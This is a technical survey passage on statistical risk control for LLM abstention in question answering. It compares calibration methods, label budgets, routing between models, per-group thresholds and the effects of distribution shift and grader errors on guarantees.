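Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, give up a finite-sample guarantee. Their method, A-CRC-QA, replaces the mean linear loss measured at each threshold with the highest mean measured at that threshold or any stricter one, so a threshold passes only if all the stricter ones pass too. They prove that the average selective risk is at most α in the limit as the calibration set grows, provided that retention doesn't shrink to zero.

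The theorem gives no bound for 1,000 labels or any other finite number. It also gives no reason to prefer A-CRC-QA to LEC, because LEC has the same guarantee in the limit. The proof relies on the measured loss approaching the true loss at every threshold at once, and when that happens, LEC's scan can't select a threshold with a clearly positive loss either.

Lin and Dong tested the method on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions). The table shows their results at a 15% target, averaged over LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the error rate among accepted answers in brackets.

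| Rule | CoQA retention | CoQA splits over target | MedMCQA retention | MedMCQA splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 33.3% (11.0%) | 0.5% | 44.9% (10.3%) | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 39.1% (12.4%) | 2.5% | 51.4% (11.8%) | 1.5% |
| A-CRC-QA | 46.2% (14.3%) | 12.5% | 58.7% (13.8%) | 8% |
| LEC | 49.5% (14.8%) | 25.5% | 62.0% (14.6%) | 19% |
| No correction | 58.6% (16.4%) | 64% | 64.3% (16.7%) | 68.5% |

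On these figures, A-CRC-QA keeps about 7 points more than Clopper-Pearson and about 3 points less than LEC, and it exceeds the target on about half as many splits as LEC.

However, the numbers are hard to trust, because the rule as printed can't accept any answers at a 15% target, so the experiments must have used a different one. The printed rule requires the highest loss so far to be at most −0.85/(n + 1). But the loss after the first, most confident answer is at least −0.15/n, and the highest loss so far can never fall below that first loss.

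The last two rows of the table are also inconsistent. LEC and the uncorrected rule differ by one permitted error, which changes the error rate by 0.2 points when about 500 answers are accepted. Yet on CoQA the two rules differ by 1.6 points in error rate and 9 points in retention. Until someone reproduces the results, they are weak evidence that A-CRC-QA improves on LEC.

### Limited expansion from a safe anchor

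Wang, Ye and colleagues repair LEC by restricting its search for a threshold. Their method, SC-LEC, first uses one set of labels to certify a safe threshold, called the anchor. It then uses a separate calibration set to look for a looser threshold, but only within a fixed number of ranks above the anchor.

The anchor's margin η determines how far the search may go. It is a lower bound on

retention × (α − selective risk)

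at the anchor, so it is large only if the anchor accepts many answers at an error rate well below the target. In the direct version of the method, SC-D, the search covers the anchor and the next h calibration scores. It picks the loosest of these thresholds where the calibration error rate is at most α.

The proof balances the safety of the anchor against the worst that the extra answers could do. By exchangeability, a new question falls among the h ranks above the anchor with probability at most h/(n + 1). If the system accepts it and gets it wrong, the loss is 1 − α. The mean linear loss is therefore at most

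−η(1 − q) + (1 − α) × h / (n + 1)

where q limits the chance that the anchor itself fails the check on the calibration set. The method chooses the largest h that keeps this at or below zero. It doesn't matter how the risk curve behaves above the anchor, because the proof assumes that every extra answer could be wrong.

For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA with a 20% target, one run certified a margin of 0.0806 and used 2,738 calibration questions. With q close to zero, h is 2,739 × 0.0806 / 0.8, or 275 after rounding down, so the search can extend over about a tenth of the calibration questions.

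For this model, the anchor alone kept 67.3% of the questions on average, and SC-D kept 77.5%. Another version, SC-S, relies on the stability theorem and kept 74.5%. SC-S has to allow for the anchor failing when any one question is removed, which narrows its search. At targets up to one third, SC-D accepts every answer that SC-S accepts from the same anchor, so an operator has little reason to choose SC-S.

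The proof makes the worst-case assumption that every extra answer is wrong, so it counts a penalty of 0.8 for each one. In the experiment, 23.4% of the extra answers were wrong, so the average penalty was only about 0.03.

Small margins stop the expansion almost entirely. On TriviaQA at the same target, SC-D raised retention for Qwen2.5-32B from 37.2% to 39.0%, and SC-S found no valid design for any of the four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, even the anchor passed certification in only 2 of 100 runs. In the four-band example, suppose the operator knows that the threshold 0.10 is safe. The margin at that threshold is 0.02, so h is 26 × 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.65, which rounds down to zero. SC-D then stays at 10% retention, while the ideal threshold would retain 62.5%.

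### Why learn then test usually keeps more

Wang, Ye and colleagues compared SC-D with learn then test, using 20 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction. Learn then test had higher retention in 51 of the 60 settings. In three settings, all on TriviaQA at a 5% target, both methods declined every question. SC-D had higher retention in the other six, by at most 0.25 points, where the model met the target while answering nearly every question.

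Some of the gaps were large. For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA with a 20% target, learn then test kept 99.9% of the questions, while SC-D kept 77.5%.

Much of this gap comes from how SC-D selected its anchor. The main experiments used the threshold with the largest certified margin, because a large margin allows a wide search. The model is wrong on about 16% of all questions, so accepting every question has a true margin of 1 × (20% − 16%), or 4 points. The stricter anchor kept 67.3% of the questions at a 5.4% error rate, for a margin of 67.3% × (20% − 5.4%), or 9.8 points, so SC-D selected it. The search from that anchor couldn't extend far enough to make up the difference.

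Wang, Ye and colleagues also tested SC-D with the loosest anchor that passed certification. The table shows retention at a 20% target when each method uses the same total number of labels.

| Benchmark and model | SC-D, largest margin | SC-D, loosest anchor | Learn then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.2% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 77.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
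| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-32B | 70.6% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 27.9% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 30.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 26.8% | 34.4% |

The loosest anchor nearly closes the gap on CommonsenseQA but not on TriviaQA. The remaining gap probably comes from the certification step. SC-LEC bounds the mean linear loss over all certification questions, including those the model declines. On TriviaQA, its allowance for sampling error was about 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B, and this allowance hardly shrinks when the model answers fewer questions. A threshold with 25% retention therefore needs an error rate below about 11% to pass at a 20% target. The exact binomial test uses only accepted answers. With the same labels and the correction for 20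 candidates, it would pass that threshold at an observed error rate of about 16%.

Learn then test and SC-D have different guarantees, so retention alone doesn't show which is better. Learn then test limits the selective risk of the threshold in use, while SC-D limits it only on average over final calibration sets, even when certification succeeds. An operator could also stop at the anchor, which has its own high-probability guarantee, and would lose that guarantee by expanding.

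SC-D and learn then test have the same bound on average selective risk once failed certifications are counted, so SC-D doesn't control the average any better in return. Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show no practical advantage for SC-D over learn then test under a common guarantee, and that learn then test may be preferable for a fixed deployment.

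## Retaining more answers under the same guarantee

An operator who needs the high-probability guarantee can still recover some of the correct answers lost to it. A tighter bound, more labels, a better score or a second model can each help, but the gain depends on why the looser threshold failed.

### Betting bounds for graded losses

When every answer is either right or wrong, replacing the Clopper-Pearson bound can gain little, because no valid test of the error count at a fixed threshold can permit more errors.

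Graded losses leave more room. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a test that works like a series of bets. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the true risk is below the target. After an accepted answer with loss x, the money is multiplied by

1 + s × (α − x)

where s is the stake. The operator can change the stake between answers but has to set it before seeing the next loss, and it can't exceed 1/(1 − α), so the money never goes below zero. If the true risk is α or higher, the bets don't make money on average. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the chance of ever reaching 1/δ to at most δ. With δ = 5%, the threshold passes once the money reaches 20.

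With right-or-wrong answers, a 10% target error rate and a stake of 0.5, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. Starting from 1, twenty right answers in a row bring the money to 2.65, one wrong answer cuts it to 1.46, and another 54 right answers bring it to 20.3. The threshold passes after 75 answers with one error.

The stake determines how the test trades speed against tolerance of errors.

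| Test | Right answer | Wrong answer | Answers needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake 0.5 | × 1.05 | × 0.55 | 62 | 75 |
| Stake 1 | × 1.10 | × 0.10 | 32 | 57 |
| Stake 1.11, the maximum | × 1.11 | × 0 | 29 | never passes |
| Clopper-Pearson | – | – | 29 | 46 |

The maximum stake matches Clopper-Pearson if there are no errors, but a single error loses all the money. With 1,000 accepted answers, the best constant stake permits 77 errors, seven fewer than Clopper-Pearson. Betting is therefore the wrong choice for a single test of right-or-wrong answers on a fixed sample.

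The betting test does much better when losses vary little. Suppose each of 1,000 accepted answers has a loss of 0.09, the example that fails the Hoeffding-Bentkus test. At a stake of 1, each answer multiplies the money by 1.01, so the money reaches 20 after 302 answers. If half of the losses are 0.04 and half are 0.14, the average is the same and the betting test needs about 344 answers. If the losses are all 0 or 1 and average 0.09, it needs about 5,200 even with the best stake.

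Empirical Bernstein bounds use the same information in a simpler way, by estimating the variance from the data. In large samples, the margin of the version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas approaches, for a one-sided bound,

σ × √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. This equals Hoeffding's margin when σ is 0.5, the largest possible value. With N = 1,000, δ = 5% and σ = 0.1, it is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding. Right-or-wrong losses near a 10% error rate have a σ of about 0.3, so the bound would permit about 79 errors, still fewer than Clopper-Pearson.

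In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting intervals were narrower than empirical Bernstein ones. Betting intervals can depend on the order of the data, because each stake may depend on earlier losses. The operator should fix the order and the staking rule in advance, because trying several and keeping the best result would be another uncorrected search.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

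A Clopper-Pearson test is valid for a single check of the data. Checking one threshold repeatedly as labels arrive and stopping at the first pass inflates the failure probability, just as testing several thresholds on shared data does. Five checks can raise it from just under 5% to 11.5%.

A betting test allows a check after every label, because Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false pass across all the checks together. It can need far fewer labels when a threshold's true risk is well below the target. With a 10% target, a Clopper-Pearson test needs about 240 accepted answers to have a 90% chance of passing a threshold whose true risk is 5%. A betting test with a stake of 0.56, the best choice for a 5% risk, needs about 180 on average. If the true risk is 2%, the betting test needs about 77 with the same stake, while the Clopper-Pearson test still uses all 240 because its sample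 size is fixed in advance.

The saving in labelled answers disappears when the true risk is close to the target. At a true risk of 8%, a stake of 0.56 loses money on average, so the threshold will probably never pass. The best stake for that risk, 0.22, needs about 1,260 answers on average. Adapting the stake to the observed losses reduces this problem, but some of the data is used up in finding a good stake. An operator who already has 1,000 labelled answers saves no labelling by stopping early and will usually retain more answers with Clopper-Pearson.

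Searching over 20 candidate thresholds with a Bonferroni correction doubles the average number of answers needed, because the money has to reach 400 instead of 20. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the correction, because the money for the first unsafe threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks.

Adaptive learn then test applies this idea to many candidate settings. As *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes it, the procedure tests only some of the candidates in each round, drops weak ones early, and can stop whenever it has enough evidence. This is most useful when each candidate needs its own resource-intensive trial, as in the paper's wireless-network examples. With abstention thresholds, one labelled answer counts towards every threshold that accepts it, so dropping a candidate usually saves little and the main saving comes from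 stopping early.

Continuous checking also helps an operator who recalibrates regularly. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines a guarantee for a sequence of calibrations on a growing dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the sequence meets the target. If the questions keep coming from the same distribution, a platform that recalibrates weekly has at most a 5% chance of any failure in a year, compared with 93% with separate calibrations.

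### Choosing which answers to label

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) reduces the number of labels further by leaving some questions unlabelled. The method gives each question a probability q of being labelled and divides any observed loss by q. If q is 25%, an error the labeller finds counts as four, which makes up on average for the three that go unseen.

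With a 10% target and a stake of 0.2, an unlabelled answer or a labelled correct answer multiplies the money by 1.02, and a labelled wrong answer multiplies it by 0.22. The bet is still fair at a true risk of 10%, but the stake now can't exceed 0.256, because a larger one could push the money below zero.

Labelling a random quarter of the questions would therefore slow the test considerably. Xu and colleagues show that, when predictions of the loss are accurate, the probability of labelling a question should be proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. An answer with a 20% chance of being wrong should get a label about four times as often as one with a 1% chance.

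The tests used simulated data and ImageNet, with a 10% risk limit, δ = 5% and labels for at most 30% of the questions on average. With the same number of labels, policies that used predicted risks reached less cautious settings than policies that labelled everything or chose at random. All the methods kept violations below 5%.

The proof requires risk to move in only one direction as the setting changes, but selective risk can both rise and fall. To use the method for abstention, an operator would have to test each threshold separately, either in a fixed order or with a correction for multiple testing.

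### When more labels help

Extra labels narrow the margin of any bound, but the gain in retention varies widely. Wang, Ye and colleagues ran learn then test with two label budgets. The larger was 2.4 times the smaller, with 6,572 labels instead of 2,738 on CommonsenseQA, 1,546 instead of 644 on ARC-Challenge, and 5,976 instead of 2,490 on TriviaQA. LEC's scan with the smaller budget roughly shows what a rule with almost no margin would keep.

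| Benchmark, model and target | Retention, fewer labels | Retention, more labels | LEC's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B, 10% | 64.7% | 67.0% | 73.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B, 5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B, 5% | 66.9% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B, 10% | 19.1% | 29.2% | 38.7% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B, 10% | 2.9% | 11.5% | 21.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B, 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |

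For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, 3,486 extra labels added about 9.2 correct answers and 0.9 wrong ones per 100 questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, 3,834 extra labels added only 1.6 correct answers and 0.6 wrong ones.

The TriviaQA threshold was probably close to the test's limit. With the larger budget, the system kept 29.2% of the questions at an error rate of 7.6%. A threshold with that retention accepts about 726 answers from the smaller calibration set, where the corrected test allows an observed error rate of up to 6.9%. If the threshold's true error rate is 7.6%, it passes on only about a quarter of calibration sets of that size. With the larger set, it accepts about 1,740 answers, the limit rises to 8.0%, and it passes about three-quarters of the time.

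A failed threshold also has worse consequences on TriviaQA, because the stricter ones often fail too and the system then declines every question. Stricter thresholds there accept fewer answers, which lowers the permitted error rate, while the true error rate falls only slowly. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate falls to about 5% at 56% retention, so when one threshold fails on a calibration set, a slightly stricter one usually passes.

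The difference depends on where the thresholds fall rather than on the benchmark itself. At a 5% target, Qwen3-8B gained 14.5 points on CommonsenseQA, because the lower target put its thresholds on the edge as well. Qwen2.5-7B kept nothing on TriviaQA at the same target with either budget. Even LEC's scan had an error rate of 7.3% there, so there may be no useful threshold on this score that meets the target.

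Before buying more labels, an operator can estimate the gain by assuming the observed error rate at the desired threshold stays the same and computing the bound with the larger number of accepted answers. This calculation is only for planning, and the final test still needs a valid rule for the combined data. Adding labels after a failed test and testing again at the full δ is another form of repeated checking.

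Many operators could also use their existing label budget better. The exact binomial test needs labels only for accepted answers, and the score alone determines which answers a threshold accepts. Suppose the operator of Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA decides in advance not to consider thresholds that retain more than 45% of answers. If only the answers that pass the loosest candidate threshold are labelled, 2,490 labels would cover about 5,530 questions, almost as many as the larger budget covered. The gain from 19% to 29% would then need more questions and model runs but hardly any more labels. But if the 45% limit turns out to be too strict, the operator would have to label more answers to go beyond it.

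### Using predicted labels

Unlabelled questions can also help if another system predicts which answers are wrong, but treating those predictions as real labels is unsafe. If an automatic grader misses half of all errors and never marks a correct answer wrong, a threshold with a 14% error rate appears to have a 7% error rate. If the target is 10%, adding more predicted labels makes this threshold more likely to pass, even though it should fail.

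Prediction-powered inference corrects for such mistakes with a smaller set of real labels. It estimates the error rate as

(mean predicted error on unlabelled answers) + (mean of actual minus predicted error on labelled answers)

The second term cancels the grader's bias on average. In the example, the grader predicts 7% on the unlabelled answers, and the labelled answers show that it misses another 7%, for a total of 14%.

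How much this helps depends on how often the grader disagrees with the real labels. Suppose the true error rate is 8%, with 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled accepted answers. The labels alone give a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. If the grader disagrees with the labels on 3% of answers, with misses and false alarms about equally common, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.58 points, equivalent to having about 2,200 labels. If it disagrees on 15%, the standard error is 1.24 points, equivalent to about 480 labels, which is worse than using the labels alone.

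Xu and colleagues build the same correction into their betting test. Inaccurate predictions make the money grow more slowly, but the guarantee still holds. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* also combines betting with prediction-powered inference to choose a system's settings when real labels are scarce. Both methods need a bound for graded losses, because a corrected loss can take values other than 0 and 1. Using such a bound gives up some of the advantage of the exact binomial test, and a small reduction in variance may not make up for that.

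Xu and colleagues suggest taking the predictions from the model being calibrated. For abstention this may add little, because the model is already confident about the accepted answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, the results of Wang, Ye and colleagues imply an error rate of about 3% among the most confident 44% of questions and about 16% among the next 21%. Which of these two bands an answer falls in explains only about 6% of the variance in errors. Finer bands would explain somewhat more, but a large gain requires a grader with information that the score lacks, such as a reference document.

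### Better scores and larger models

Changing the score or the model can raise retention by more than any refinement of the test. With the same guarantee and number of labels, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-32B raised retention under learn then test at a 10% target from 64.7% to 76.8% on CommonsenseQA, and from 0.5% to 19.1% on TriviaQA. The larger model is more expensive to run on every question.

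Scores that compare several sampled answers also require extra computation for every question in use, whereas labels are needed only once for each calibration. The gain from extra samples shrinks as their number grows. When Wang, Aniri and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, doubling the number of samples from 5 to 10 raised LEC's power at a 10% target by 5.6 points, and doubling it again added only 2.0 points.

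### Passing declined questions to a second model

Routing limits the extra computation to the harder questions. In the two-model version of LEC, the first model answers if its score is at or below its threshold. Otherwise the question goes to the second model, which has its own threshold, and if that model also declines, the system abstains. Wang, Aniri and colleagues search for the pair of thresholds with which the system accepts the most calibration questions, subject to the same condition as before, K + 1 ≤ αN, where K is now the number of errors made by the whole system and N is the number of answers it accepts.

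They paired LLaMA-3.1-8B with three Qwen2.5 models on CommonsenseQA. The table shows the average number of correct answers accepted per 100 test questions.

| Qwen model and target | LLaMA alone | Qwen alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 15% | 61.6 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% | 50.9 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 15% | 61.6 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 10% | 50.9 | 74.4 | 74.8 |

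The second model adds about two correct answers per 100 questions in the first three rows and 0.3 in the last. LLaMA was the less accurate model in all three pairs, with about 75% of its answers correct overall, compared with 77% to 84% for the Qwen models. Its contribution therefore comes from questions where its confidence is high and the Qwen model's isn't. A much stronger second model might add more, but these experiments don't test that.

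Wang, Aniri and colleagues also say that pairing the Qwen models with LLaMA lets them reach a 5% target that none of them can reach alone, but in effect LLaMA is answering all the questions. At that target, LLaMA alone accepts 1,776.13 correct answers on average, and the pairs accept between 1,776.13 and 1,776.18.

The theorem for the two-model system has the same gap as the one for a single model, because its proof repeats the faulty step with a pair of thresholds. The six-question counterexample still works if the second model is always wrong, since the first model then has to supply all five correct calibration answers. The system again answers only when its answer is wrong, so its average selective risk is 100%.

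Wang, Ye and colleagues note that their stability argument extends to routing only if someone proves a bound for the specific routing rule. They describe LEC's reduction as a foundation for BalanceRAG (2026), which calibrates a cascade of models that answer using retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation). Anyone auditing BalanceRAG, or another system built on LEC, should check whether its proof depends on the faulty step.

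Wang, Ye and colleagues also tested a simpler form of routing, in which a second model answers everything the first one declines. They used SC-D with a 20% target to set the threshold for Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA and sent the remaining 32.8% of questions to Qwen2.5-32B. The whole system was wrong on 16.1% of questions, compared with 16.0% for the larger model alone, and used the larger model for only a third of them. The smaller model was wrong on 8.0% of the answers it kept, so the larger model must have been wrong on about a third of the questions it received, about twice its error rate on the full benchmark. The guarantee covers only the answers that the smaller model kept.

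Learn then test can give the whole system a high-probability guarantee if the operator treats each pair of thresholds as one candidate, but testing more candidates requires a larger correction. With 20 thresholds for each model there are 400 pairs, and the Bonferroni limit for 1,000 accepted answers at a 10% target falls from 73 errors to 66. This stricter limit could cancel a gain of two correct answers per 100 questions. The operator can avoid the correction by using part of the labels to choose one pair, by any rule, and testing only that pair on the rest. If the test part contains 1,000 answers that the system accepts, the pair passes with up to 84 errors.

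## Guarantees for separate groups and under changed conditions

The methods described so far limit the error rate over all accepted answers, provided that future questions resemble the calibration questions. The error rate for any one group of users can still exceed that limit, and the limit is no longer guaranteed when the questions, the model or the grading changes.

### One threshold, unequal groups

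The same uncertainty score can correspond to different error rates in different groups. With a single threshold, the model therefore makes too many errors on groups where it is overconfident and abstains too often on groups where it is underconfident. This can happen even when the overall error rate meets the target.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured abstentions by sending 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial services that return a probability for every option on a fixed list. The system accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.9. When a user asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker got an answer. Overall, the system accepted the model's answers to 59% of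 requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It rejected correct answers to 32% of all requests in Swahili, compared with 22% in English.

The error rate among accepted answers was at most 8.2% in every language on all three services, so an auditor who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

Separate thresholds did not remove the gap. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error rate, gpt-6-luna answered 58% of English requests and an average of 41% in the other languages. Its scores separate right from wrong answers less well in those languages, and changing the threshold can't fix that. At the 0.9 threshold, translating requests into English first cut the gap from about 9–12 points to about 1 point among requests that the model got right in both languages.

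Abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model's most confident answers for that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

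Misleading cues can cause this. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once training had made the model about equally accurate across groups.

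A later test shows that the choice of score matters too. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, set thresholds to answer about 80% of images. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, the usual score (the top class's lead over the runner-up) left the least-served group's answer rate 13 to 22 points below the overall rate. Using the top class's raw score alone cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in different settings, the same switch raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points and barely narrowed the gap for one of the three models. An operator therefore has to compare scores on data from the actual application.

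### What separate calibration costs

The direct way to protect each group is to give it its own threshold and test. Suppose 1,000 accepted calibration answers are split equally among ten groups, with a 10% target error rate and δ = 5%. The standard error of a measured error rate near the target rises from 0.95 percentage points for all 1,000 answers to 3 percentage points for each group of 100. The last column assumes that every group's true error rate at the tested threshold is 5%.

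| Test | Accepted answers | Errors permitted | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test for everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | almost 100% |
| Ten tests, each at δ = 5% | 100 each | 4 (4%) | 44% |
| Ten tests, each at δ = 0.5% | 100 each | 2 (2%) | 12% |

All ten groups are well within the target, but on average only four or five pass. In the second row, there is also up to a 40% chance that at least one group gets an unsafe threshold. In the third row, that chance is at most 5%, but only about one group in ten passes.

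Some groups may be too small to pass the test even if the model makes no errors. A group with 20 accepted answers can't meet a 10% error target, because the exact test needs at least 29 answers even when all are correct. Dividing δ by ten to cover ten groups raises that minimum to 51. At a 5% target the corrected minimum is 104, so ten groups of 100 would all get no answers, even if the model had made no errors in 1,000.

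To permit an 8.4% error rate in every group again, before any correction, the operator needs 1,000 accepted answers from each group, or 10,000 in total. Each test uses only its own group's answers, so it helps to give small groups a larger share of the labels than they have of the traffic. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, fixed-sequence testing certified a threshold in more than half of cases on only two of the three services, and only with at least 300 labels per language, or over 15,000 in all.

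### Falling back to a larger group

Salem and colleagues proposed a compromise in July 2026 that arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the root, broad subjects below and narrower groups at the ends of the branches.

1. Each group in the tree gets its own threshold from a Clopper-Pearson test, with δ divided by the number of groups.
2. A new question first meets the threshold of its narrowest group.
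3. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question's score is too high for it, the question moves up to the next larger group.
4. The system abstains if the question fails at every level.

A larger group receives only the questions that its subgroups did not answer. These tend to be harder, so the method calibrates each larger group on them alone. Small groups benefit because the method can pool unanswered questions from several groups to certify a threshold they share.

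The guarantee is meant to hold for every threshold in the tree at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. It applies to all the answers a threshold accepts, taken together, so the error rate for a single group can be higher. Suppose the root accepts 100 leftover answers, 50 from each of two groups, and 8 are wrong. The overall error rate is 8%, but one group could have 1 error (2%) and the other 7 (14%).

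Like CIC's pseudocode, the method doesn't correct for its search over thresholds. It tries 100 candidates for each group and keeps the loosest that passes, but divides δ only by the number of groups. The experiments use a version that reuses the same labels at every level, which adds to the probability of failure. Salem and colleagues estimated the added probability at under 1% on average, but it reached about 34% in the worst case. Giving each level its own labels avoids this addition but lowered retention by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

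The table compares the method with a single threshold on ARC-Challenge, at a 10% target and δ = 5%. Error rates among accepted answers are in brackets.

| Model | Single threshold | Tree of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% (7.0%) | 47.8% (1.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% (6.7%) | 47.5% (2.0%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% (5.4%) | 8.4% (2.5%) |

For Qwen3-4B, the tree drops 37 answers per 100 questions, of which about 32 were right and 5 were wrong. Dividing δ among the groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 dropped answers.

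Much of the protection comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until its retention matched the tree's, the threshold protected the groups about as well as the tree in five of six comparisons. The tree's advantage is that it finds a safe level of retention by itself, whereas the threshold's level had to be set from the tree's.

These groups were also unusual in that they divided questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty score, because ARC-Challenge had no subject labels. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with subject labels, Llama-3.1-8B's retention fell from 9.1% to 2.7%, and the other two models answered almost no questions under either method.

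### Why a cautious bound doesn't cover change

An upper confidence bound accounts only for an unlucky sample from the calibration distribution. Suppose half of 1,000 accepted calibration answers concern common conditions, with a 3% error rate, and half concern rare ones, with a 13.8% error rate. The overall error rate is 8.4%, so the threshold passes a 10% target. If rare conditions later make up 70% of accepted answers, the error rate rises to 10.6%, above the target.

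The margin below the target may absorb a small shift, but it isn't designed to, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 10,000 accepted answers, the bound permits an observed error rate of 9.5%, half a percentage point below the target.

**New questions.** Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half in the experiment where a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. Qwen3-4B's average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, but separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions kept it at 3.4%. A shift can also make a system decline questions it could answer correctly. When the calibration set contained only hard questions, the system declined every easy one. With a threshold set on easy questions, it would have answered them all with a 0.8% error rate.

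A change in the mix of questions usually shows up without labels, in the share of traffic from each group, the distribution of scores or the retention. These measures may not reveal a change in which answers are right. If a hospital revises its dosing guideline, the model still gives the old answer with the same score, and only fresh labels can show that the answer is now wrong.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports a similar failure with an air-quality sensor. For each input, no more than 1.6% of winter readings fell outside the range of earlier readings, yet one method's 95% prediction intervals contained the true value only 69% to 74% of the time.

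**An updated model.** A new model version, a new prompt or lower numerical precision changes the answers and the scores, so the old threshold falls at a different point in the score distribution. Salem and colleagues switched three models to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows retention on ARC-Challenge at a 10% target, with error rates in brackets.

| Model | Old prompt | New prompt, old threshold | New prompt, recalibrated |
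|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.9% (7.3%) | 67.4% (20.3%) | 36.0% (6.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% (7.7%) | 52.5% (4.3%) | 64.0% (7.5%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.1% (7.3%) | 35.4% (4.8%) | 46.0% (7.1%) |

Retention fell by 17 to 20 points in all three cases. For Qwen3-4B the error rate nearly tripled, while the other two models became more accurate than they needed to be and abstained too often. A drop in retention is therefore a reason to recalibrate, but the operator can't tell from it which problem has occurred.

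Providers make some updates without notice. When Yao and colleagues tested gpt-6-luna, its name had no version number, whereas the other two services included the exact version in every response. An operator can detect a silent update by sending the same few hundred questions every day and comparing the scores.

**Wrong correctness labels.** Suppose an automatic grader passes a share m of wrong answers and fails a share f of right ones. A threshold with true selective risk R then has a measured error rate of

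R × (1 − m) + (1 − R) × f

A lenient grader hides errors, so if it marks 20% of wrong answers as correct (m = 20%) and no correct answers as wrong (f = 0), a measured error rate of 8.4% means a true rate of 10.5%. A harsh grader can make the model abstain even when its answers are right. If f is 10%, the measured error rate is 10% even when every answer is correct, and no threshold can pass a 10% target except by luck.

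Experiments with random label errors mostly show the second problem. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen3-4B's retention fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by vision-language models, flipping 15% of labels raised abstention from 25% to 77%. Badshah and colleagues found that many of their settings produced almost no answers with 20% of labels flipped, and they describe this as the desirable way to fail.

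That reassurance holds only for random flips, which create more false errors than they hide because most answers near a useful threshold are right. But real graders tend to err in one direction. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which language-model judges recognised fewer than a quarter of bad outputs as bad. If such a judge never marked a good answer as bad, a measured error rate of 8.4% would mean a true rate of at least 33.6%.

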